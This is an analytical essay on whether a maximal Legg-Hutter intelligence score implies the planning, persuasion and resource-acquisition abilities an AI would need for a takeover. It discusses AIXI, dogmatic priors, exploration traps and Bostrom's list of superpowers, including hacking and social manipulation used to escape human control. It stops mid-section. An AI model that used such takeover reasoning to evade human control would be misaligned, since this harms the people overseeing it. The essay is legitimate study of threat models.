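# Does a maximal intelligence score imply the abilities needed to take over?

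## Formal intelligence scores and the abilities a takeover would need

The Legg-Hutter score is a mathematical measure of intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in full in 2007. It rates any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, by its average success across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

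Some arguments that advanced AI could take control from humanity start from a notion of intelligence very close to this score. On this reasoning, a machine would be far more intelligent than people and so could prevail over them. "Takeover" here means that an AI system gains lasting control of enough resources and institutions that humans can no longer overrule it. This is close to what *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear path to regaining it. To take over while people resist, a system would need to be very good at planning, persuading and acquiring resources. The formula for the score includes none of these abilities, so the question is whether a very high score implies them anyway.

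### How the score works

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. Most describe an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it does not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this into a definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and deliberately do not list which capacities an agent must have.

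To turn the sentence into mathematics, they let an agent and an environment take turns. An environment is any process that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, where a reward is a number between 0 and 1. Since the rewards settle what counts as doing well, every environment comes with its own goal. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action given everything it has observed so far. The score of a policy π, written Υ(π), is then

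Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum Σ runs over all computable environments μ.

The Two Coins Game, one of Legg and Hutter's examples, illustrates the symbols. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The game is the environment, μ. "Always say one" is a policy, π, and so is "count the heads so far and switch if the coins look biased".

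V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect from the game. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so suppose a correct guess in round k pays 2^(−k) instead of a dollar. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so "always say one" has a V of 1/2. "Always say two" has a V of 1/4, and guessing at random has a V of 1/3.

The remaining term, K(μ), is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fair-coin game takes 20 bits and a version whose bias follows an intricate schedule takes 30. The fair game then has a weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million, and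 the intricate one has a weight of 2^(−30), about one in a billion. For a player who always says one, the fair game adds 2^(−20) × 1/2 to the final score, and the rest comes from the infinitely many other environments.

Equal weights are impossible over an infinite set of environments, so Legg and Hutter chose weights that express Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 writes 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

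The score depends heavily on breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would beat it. The score also rewards looking ahead, at least a little. Another of the toy environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round, while climbing gives nothing but leads to a ride down that gives sixteen times the resting reward in one round. An agent that looks only at the next reward has no reason to climb. One that looks two rewards ahead keeps climbing, and collects more than five times as much in total as an agent that rests forever. This takes far less planning than a strategy for defeating governments would.

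### AIXI, the agent with the maximal score

AIXI is the ideal agent with the highest possible score. Hutter described it some years before he and Legg derived the measure from it. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. Its starting probabilities are the weights 2^(−K(μ)), or universal prior, which make simpler environments exponentially more likely. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted something else become less probable. It then works through the futures that could follow each available action and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward.

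AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an action likely to resolve a useful uncertainty already has a high expected reward in the long run, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough. The paper also points out that AIXI is best on average, but not in every environment.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. Legg and Hutter offer a definition rather than a test, and any practical test could sample only a finite number of environments. Any claim that a future system "has a very high Legg-Hutter score" is therefore an estimate. Legg and Hutter thought even humans might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

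*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still uses the score to give some grounding to the term "artificial superintelligence", though expressly not in a literal way. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues add that even such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since some experiments run only in real time and building things takes energy and materials.

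Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper sounds bolder, concluding from theorems about AIXI that agents with very high scores are "extremely powerful and general". The theorems concern reward, and "powerful" here means good at collecting reward across many environments. Showing that such agents would also have power over people requires a separate argument.

### One word, two meanings

Writers on AI risk found the formalism useful because it works for any goal. If the rewards change, the same agent pursues the new goal just as well. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal. He was defending a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

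Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the orthogonality thesis does not fit the argument it is meant to support. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

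Müller and Cannon will grant both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, across virtually every domain that people care about. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition and AIXI as examples. An argument whose key term changes meaning in this way is invalid. They also don't think that one meaning can work for both premises, because a general intelligence might reconsider its goals, and a merely instrumental one might never consider anything beyond its immediate problem (their argument about "frames").

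The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. In the stock example, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible turns the world into them. To do this, it needs great skill at achieving goals, which is what instrumental intelligence is. Häggström says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He leaves open whether objective moral truths exist that would lead such a machine to revise its goals on reflection, a question that bears on what the machine would want.

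Häggström's reply makes the argument valid again, but either definition of "instrumental intelligence" leaves something to be shown. If it means the ability to get one's way in this world against people who object, then a machine with enough of it escapes human control by definition, and all the doubt shifts to whether a given machine has it and how anyone could tell. If it means a high Legg-Hutter score, the meaning is precise and stays the same in both premises. But the formula has no term for humans, control or opposition, so someone still has to show that machines with high scores escape human control.

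Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this dispute by holding that the argument requires only systems that are highly capable at the tasks that help an agent gain power, not a unified notion of general intelligence. They suggest the word "supercapability" for this. That seems right, though it gives up the convenience of a single number, since those tasks have to be identified and examined individually.

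### What a takeover would take

The best-known list of such tasks is the six "cognitive superpowers" in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The table sorts them under planning, persuasion and resource acquisition, and describes how each would be used in a takeover. The descriptions follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter.

| Bostrom's ability | Use in a takeover | Where it belongs |
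|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | No single heading; it could strengthen the other five |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Planning |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | Persuasion |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Resource acquisition |
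| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Resource acquisition |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Resource acquisition |

The sorting is rough because technology research, for instance, takes planning and experiments before it yields anything a system could use. Bostrom also thinks a system with only some of the six abilities might build the rest, but that is a separate, contested claim.

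More importantly, he calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so being better than any one strategist or hacker is not enough. An agent's Legg-Hutter score does not depend on how other agents perform, which Legg and Hutter list among the virtues of their measure. But whether a takeover succeeds depends almost entirely on how other agents perform. The same policy, with the same score, might succeed against an unprepared world and fail against one with good computer security and AI systems of its own.

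The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts for a related reason that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, where the elephant has a much bigger brain but does not control the mouse's world.

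### The inference in steps

Written out in full, the route from score to takeover looks like this:

1. **High score.** An AI system has a Legg-Hutter score far above that of any human.
2. **Competence in our world.** Because it does well on average over all computable environments, it also does well in the one where it actually finds itself.
3. **Missing inputs obtained.** Where it lacks knowledge, means of physical action, experiments or people's trust, it uses its competence to get them.
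4. **Takeover-relevant abilities.** With those inputs it can plan, persuade and acquire resources at the level needed to prevail against organised human opposition.
5. **Success against opposition.** It does prevail, and its control lasts.

Each step after the first can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If each of those four steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the whole inference has about a 41 per cent chance. Defenders of the inference would put the figures higher. Their general reply is that optimization power, the ability to find actions that bring about a chosen outcome in any domain, carries over from one task to the next and can be used to acquire whatever is missing.

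Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out a similar chain, in which a superintelligent agent comes into existence, has or quickly acquires the critical knowledge, and converts it into control just as quickly. Knowledge and control together amount to catastrophic competence. Luuk concludes that most of these links depend on gaining knowledge or control quickly rather than on intelligence alone.

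That conclusion follows partly from Luuk's definition of intelligence. If two systems have the same knowledge and computing budget, he considers the one that proposes better hypotheses more intelligent, so his definition excludes knowledge and control. The Legg-Hutter score does not exclude them. An agent has to learn each environment as it goes, and its total reward already reflects how well it finds out and obtains what it needs there. This favours the defenders, at least on average.

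Luuk's chain also includes misuse, which the five steps omit because they concern what a system could do, not what it would try to do. The literature often conflates the two. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) identifies an example in Bostrom's own writing, where "intelligence amplification" is on his list of superpowers and "cognitive enhancement", much the same activity, is on his list of things that a wide range of agents would want. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, separates the premise about ability from the premises about goals. The ability premise credits the machine with "cognitive and physical means" to bring all resources on earth under its control, but an intelligence score alone does not imply any physical means.

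*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether an AI would have a motive to take over, without disputing that it could have the ability. It argues that the leading defences of the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power do not establish a strong enough version of that claim. Even if this is correct, a person could still order a capable system to seize power.

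Even if one of the five steps fails, a takeover could still happen by other means. Bales and colleagues describe two routes that don't require an exceptional score. Software is easy to copy, so very many moderately capable systems might gain power by cooperating. People might also hand power to AI systems because they are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones.

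## What a maximal score guarantees about performance in one particular world

The second step of the inference, from a high score to competence in the agent's own world, can fail because the score is an average over infinitely many environments. An agent can have an excellent average and still do badly in one of them, and a short calculation shows how badly.

### How little one world weighs

Imagine an agent that learns at the outset which environment it is in, and then acts as well as any policy could there. Let S be its score. Real agents have to find out where they are, but S is a useful benchmark for them. If V*(μ) is the highest expected reward that any policy could get in μ, a policy π falls short of the benchmark by

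S − Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × (V*(μ) − V(π, μ))

The last bracket is π's loss in μ. It is never negative, because no policy beats the best achievable. When every term of a sum is zero or more, the whole sum is at least as large as any single term. So for any one environment μ, its weight times π's loss there is at most S − Υ(π). Dividing by the weight gives

loss of π in μ ≤ 2^(K(μ)) × (S − Υ(π))

This guarantee is meaningful in very simple environments. If π falls short of S by 0.0001, its loss in a 10-bit environment is at most 1,024 × 0.0001, or about 0.1 out of a possible 1. But the maximum possible loss doubles with each additional bit. A 1,000-bit environment, which contains about as much information as 125 characters of plain text, has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so an agent could fail completely there and lose no more than that from its score.

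### A maximal scorer that fails

A high score permits failure in a particular world, and the highest possible score can even require it, as an example with two worlds and one button shows. World A has a weight of 3/4 and gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses the button and 0 otherwise. World B has a weight of 1/4 and gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent presses the button and 1 otherwise. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before it chooses.

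| Choice | Reward in A | Reward in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Don't press | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Benchmark agent, which knows the world | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximal scorer presses. If it is in B, it loses the whole reward and can't recover any of it later. This is consistent with the bound, since the shortfall from S is 0.25, and dividing that by B's weight of 1/4 gives an allowed loss of 1, which is the whole reward.

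A cleverer agent would have had the same problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) discusses a similar pair of environments, which goes back to Hutter. In one, the first action leads to "heaven" (a reward of 1 forever) and the second to "hell" (a reward of 0 forever), and in the other the two actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets the lowest possible reward in one of the two environments. This kind of problem is familiar in decision theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a 1967 textbook in which the statistician Thomas Ferguson calls situations where a single rule is best for every possible state of the world "rare and uninteresting".

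Such pairs also limit how informative the loss bound can be. Suppose that each member of a heaven-and-hell pair takes 30 bits to describe. Every policy, including AIXI, loses the weight of at least one member, so it falls short of S by at least 2^(−30), about one in a billion. For a world of 1,000 bits, the bound on the loss is then at least 2^970. The largest possible loss is 1, so the bound rules out no loss in that world, even for a policy with the highest possible score.

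Even an agent guaranteed to behave optimally may achieve very little, because "optimal" means the best achievable from the agent's position. An agent whose only action is to switch a heater on or off can do so perfectly and still have no influence on anything else. In many environments, an agent can also succeed without any control over others. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent correctly labels the number of the current round "prime" or "composite". An agent can get the maximum reward there with arithmetic alone.

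### The choice of reference machine

The calculation took the weights as given, but they depend on the choice of reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. A program may be short in one machine's language and long in another's, so K depends on the machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the interpreter's length. This fixed difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, but it can matter a lot for the weights, since a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter knew that the score depends on the machine, but they expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents.

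Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigated how much an unlucky or malicious choice of universal prior can affect the intelligence score. If you shrink all the weights in a universal prior by the same factor and give the freed weight to a single environment, the result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Suppose the favoured environment gets 0.999 of the total weight, and the agent's first action there leads permanently to either maximum reward ("heaven") or no reward ("hell"). Every deterministic agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so its score depends almost entirely on that one action.

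The same lemma yields what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however poor, such as doing nothing. The prior favours an environment that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary prior has 1 per cent, deviating is worth at most 0.01 to AIXI, even if it would bring the maximum reward of 1 under the ordinary prior. So AIXI keeps to the policy unless it expects less than about 0.01 from doing so. Experience never corrects the mistake, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent deviates.

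This can make AIXI worse than a coin. In a task that pays for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing gets half. (If AIXI cares only about the very next reward, it does predict well, because then no threat of later punishment can move it.)

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when it is graded with an ordinary prior. An ordinary AIXI can also score almost nothing if someone looks up its first action and grades it with a prior that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever. And for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is some universal prior under which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

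Nobody would seriously choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but they found no good rule for excluding them. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. This would still admit the dogmatic machine with the 1 per cent threshold, which needs about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter for the other direction can also be short, because it needs little beyond descriptions of the standard machine and the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but found that the weighting he needed does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026)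 adds the condition that a class of machines suited to induction must not be able to assign arbitrary weights.

A claim that a system has a very high score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the machine. With a sensible machine the claim is informative, and the dogmatic constructions are no evidence that sensible machines produce dogmatic agents. But even the most natural machine would favour simple worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* objects to Occam's razor, pointing out that simplicity and complexity exist side by side in nature, as when cells make up plants and mammals. Choosing the most natural machine would not answer that objection.

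### When AIXI stops exploring

More evidence does not always correct a bad prior. Hutter once conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall from the best achievable performance would shrink towards zero in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in papers of 2010 and 2013. Leike, who restates the proof, reports that Orseau calls the phenomenon the "good enough effect". At some point AIXI judges its current strategy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it would gain.

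Cohen and colleagues give a small example with a similar agent. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first round, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting rounds. It values each reward at 90 per cent of the same reward one round earlier.

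At the start, a plan to try the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the change is still to come is then about 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, and it becomes less worthwhile the longer the agent waits. The agent therefore never tries again, and if the second action starts giving reward in round 500, the agent keeps collecting half of what it could have had.

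Orseau proves this more generally. The proof lets the agent settle in one environment, then constructs another that is identical up to that point but afterwards offers a path to the full reward. The agent never tries that path, so it falls short by exactly 1/2 from then on. This happens to every agent that simply maximises expected reward under a fixed universal prior, so a better choice of machine would not prevent it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to agents that interact with one another, also states that AIXI may never converge to optimal action if its prior is bad.

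The remedy is to explore more than expected reward alone would justify. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore described in 2013, adds bursts of exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and lowers that threshold over time. Its average shortfall shrinks to zero for any reference machine. Thompson sampling picks one environment at random, according to the agent's current probabilities, and acts for a while as though it were the true one. Leike proved that its expected shortfall also shrinks to zero in the long run. These results apply to ideal agents, however. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent can become optimal in this sense in every computable environment.

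The guarantee, known as asymptotic optimality, only compares the agent with the best anyone could do from the agent's present position, even if the agent has ruined that position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which introduces an agent with an especially strong version of the guarantee, warns that an agent that destroys itself on the first step also qualifies, because every action after that earns 0 and is therefore optimal.

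Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, an agent with the strong guarantee ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated". Incapacitated here means that the agent can no longer reach any situation in which it could destroy itself. The agent must keep trying everything it can, because if it gave up on a course of action after a finite number of attempts, it would fail to become optimal in a computable environment where one more attempt leads to near-maximal reward forever. If a course of action carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and an agent that survives them must still keep trying.

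One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and so never found out. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring. Leike states the dilemma in a sentence he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

The dilemma disappears where mistakes are reversible. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted badly can later regain most of what it lost. In such an environment, with suitable discounting of future rewards, an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per round falls towards zero. A takeover attempt probably isn't recoverable, since people who caught a system trying would have good reason to shut it down. An AIXI-like system might then dismiss a route to takeover too early and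 never discover that it works. A system that explored everything would eventually try a route that got it switched off.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a middle course between the two. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor while needing its help less and less. Mentee also outperformed its mentor in a simple simulated environment. The formal guarantee, however, is only that Mentee will at least match its mentor, which would not by itself ensure that a system is better than people at anything.

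### General methods and the speed of learning

Defenders of the inference can fairly object that most of these results show what is possible, not what is likely. The loss bound allows an agent to excel everywhere except in our world, but it is hard to see how anyone would end up with such an agent by accident, because it would have to recognise our world and then behave badly there. Real systems use general methods. A method that learns well, plans well and copes with surprises in millions of varied environments will probably do so in the next one, and any weakness it has will show up in many environments.

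This reply works well against the idea of an isolated failure, but less well against weaknesses that affect a whole class of worlds. Suppose, to invent a figure, that all environments containing organised opponents of roughly human ability have a combined weight of one in a billion. A method that failed in every one of them would lose at most a billionth from its score, even though the failure would be widespread and would be decisive in a takeover attempt.

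A near-maximal score also doesn't strictly require a general method. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could memorise what AIXI would do in the first k steps and then repeat one arbitrary action forever. If each step counts for 95 per cent of the one before, everything after step 100 makes up only 0.6 per cent of the total value. An agent with a table covering 100 steps would come within 0.6 percentage points of the maximum, even though it would behave senselessly from step 101. With ten possible observations per step, the table would need about 10^100 entries, so nobody could build it. Any agent that fits in a real computer has to compress, which is a reason to expect general methods, but that reason comes from the limits of hardware and not from the score.

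A stronger reply is that although AIXI may give a complex world a tiny prior weight, it updates that weight as it learns, and it learns very fast. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that AIXI's method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, makes only a finite total error over an infinite sequence. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this theorem as the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity.

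In the simplest case the data are a string of bits. At each step one takes the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1, and squares it. The expected sum of these squares, over the whole infinite future, is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, where K is the complexity of the process that generates the string. The figure follows from a more general bound in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives K × ln 2 plus a constant, because it counts the error on both possible bits.)

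For a process of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, so on average a system can make at most about 1,400 errors that large, and at most about 35,000 errors of 0.1 or more. A system that takes in millions of observations would soon have made most of its errors. The complexity of the world appears in this limit only as a factor, whereas in the loss bound it appeared in the exponent, as 2^1000. A world can therefore be quick to learn even if it has negligible weight in the score.

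The theorem covers only the history that the agent experiences. As Leike explains, AIXI comes to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it need not learn what other policies would have brought. In the button example, an agent that has pressed the button in world B will predict its future almost perfectly, because the reward is 0 every time. Its total prediction error, including the surprise when it pressed the button, is small and well within the bound of 347, even though it has lost all future reward. Some things also can't be learned from any amount of passive observation. And no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to systems that approximate it.

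### Scores that take data into account

If learning is what makes a high scorer dangerous, it makes sense to ask how well an agent performs after it has seen much of the world. Genewein and colleagues insist on this when they use the score to characterise superintelligence. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network architecture together with its training method, judged over a whole lifetime of learning. A finished model has already absorbed its training data, so it should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. They add that a specialised system, such as a large network, may outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI eventually outperforms it as the set grows broader.

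New evidence can change the maximal scorer's choice in the button example. Suppose that before choosing, it can see a warning light that comes on with a probability of 99 per cent in world B and 1 per cent in world A. If the light is on, the probability of B rises from 25 to about 97 per cent by Bayes' rule, so the maximal scorer no longer presses the button.

The loss bound improves in the same way, because the updated probability replaces the prior weight. Suppose an agent's observations have raised the probability of its actual world from 10^(−301) to 1 per cent. If its expected loss, averaged over the worlds that are still possible, is 0.001, its loss in the actual world is at most 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1, which would be a substantial guarantee. A system that has read much of what people have written about banks, computer networks and governments starts with evidence of this kind, so the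 prior weight of 10^(−301) is misleading for it.

However, data help only where they distinguish between the candidate worlds. Two worlds may both fit everything an agent has read but differ in whether a certain bank transfer sets off a silent alarm. Until the agent finds evidence about the alarm, the worlds' relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, so the choice of reference machine still matters. Dogmatic priors exploit this lack of evidence. How much the prior matters in practice depends on how much an agent could infer about a takeover from similar cases, without attempting one.

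Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that act in this one. They consider keeping only tasks of "current and future human interest", but this would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees and require strong assumptions about which tasks belong. A milder option keeps every computable environment but gives more weight to the relevant ones, which amounts to choosing a different reference machine. They grant that this choice may matter in practice, though theorists often treat it as irrelevant. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it.

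The milder version uses the same freedom to choose weights that Leike and Hutter used to build dogmatic priors. If half of the weight lay on the actual world, an agent within 0.01 of the benchmark S could lose at most 0.02 there. To assign the weights that way, someone would already have to know a great deal about the actual world, including how its people and institutions respond to an agent that works against them. A high score on the reweighted measure could then be evidence of an ability to take over, but that would be because someone had given heavy weight to tasks such as planning, persuasion and acquiring resources against opposition, and had found a way to estimate how the agent does on them.

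## Missing knowledge: what data can supply and what needs experiments

The third step of the inference, applied to knowledge, is that a system lacking a decisive fact about its own world might find it out. How plausible this is depends on whether the fact is already on record, follows from data that people have collected, or can be learned only through a new observation.

Proteins give examples of all three. Anyone can look up the amino acid sequence of a well-studied protein in a public database. The protein's folded shape may not be on record, but a good enough program can work it out from the sequence. Usually only a laboratory test can show whether a newly designed molecule will stick to that protein.

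Some questions that once needed experiments can later be answered from existing data. For decades, biologists found the shapes of proteins by experiment. Then AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learnt to predict many of these shapes from the proteins' sequences. People who think a maximal intelligence score implies the abilities needed to take over can fairly cite this as a case in which better reasoning replaced laboratory work. But AlphaFold learnt from many thousands of shapes that laboratories had already measured.

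### How much a clever observer could infer

The best-known argument that a clever observer needs very little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern stops after about a month and a half, when it has carried about four million bits, or half a megabyte. People notice that neighbouring parts of the pattern resemble one another, as neighbouring points in a picture do. After years of work, one of their two leading theories is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space.

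A second picture arrives ten years later and supports that theory. The third forces a major revision of the physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity's universe is probably a simulation on one of their computers. People study the senders' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and trick one of them into mixing some vials that assemble into tiny machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the senders. The humans in the story represent a fast, intelligent AI, and the senders represent us.

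Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can reveal. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks even Einstein came nowhere near this limit. In the story's most quoted passage, a superintelligence connected to a webcam is already considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it sees the third frame of a falling apple.

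A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that three frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates, but not why it accelerates. The camera could be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the observer has to assume an enormous body out of view, and a preference for simple hypotheses counts against that.

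More footage of the same kind would not help much. Two falling apples attract each other, but if they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, gravity moves each one less than two billionths of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, much less than a light breeze would. Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between objects in the 18th century. As titotal says, nobody conducts such an experiment by accident. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass illustrate the difficulty, because they are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

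Commenters on the essay defended Yudkowsky. One argued that Newton's law and general relativity predict nearly the same force between everyday objects, so observing that force doesn't favour either theory, and that relativity may be about as simple for a mind fluent in the mathematics. titotal answered that relativity was a natural step for Einstein because he knew a great deal about light and electromagnetism, which an observer with three frames would not. Another commenter pointed out that AIXI would also have to work out that there is a camera and that it is on a planet with apples, details that take far more bits to describe than the law of gravity. A third thought a gigabyte of video might be enough.

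Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is true of AIXI almost by definition, because AIXI's hypotheses include every computable theory before it sees the first frame. But a hypothesis helps with planning only if it is probable enough to act on, and titotal seems right that the frames can't make relativity probable. The limit on prediction errors from the previous section doesn't change this, because an observer can correctly predict how every apple falls without knowing what makes it fall.

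The webcam example is mostly irrelevant to a takeover. titotal concedes that no real system would be so constrained, and one with internet access could look up the laws of physics. Even in the story, people read the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments the senders have done.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI's capabilities, gives another reason to expect limits. In remarks quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where any improvement eventually becomes marginal. Chollet grants that clever people have not reached the bound. Yudkowsky also accepts a bound. The two differ mainly on how far below it people are, and neither gives a measurement that would settle this.

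### When more of the same data doesn't help

Even an observer at the bound can't answer some questions from the data it has. Econometricians call these identification problems, meaning gaps in knowledge that more data of the same kind does not shrink. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, focuses on these problems.

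Suppose that doctors gave a new treatment to 60 per cent of patients with some disease, and 70 per cent of those treated recovered. What share would have recovered if everyone had been treated? The answer is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × r

where r is the recovery rate that the other 40 per cent of patients would have had with the treatment. Nobody gave it to them, so nobody observed r. If none of them would have recovered, the answer is 42 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 82 per cent. The data are compatible with everything in between, and records of a million more patients treated in the same way would leave the range exactly as wide.

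The range narrows only if one adds an assumption about r:

| Assumption about the untreated patients | Recovery if everyone were treated |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| With treatment, their recovery rate would be within 10 points of 70% | 66% to 74% |
| With treatment, their recovery rate would be exactly 70% | 70% |

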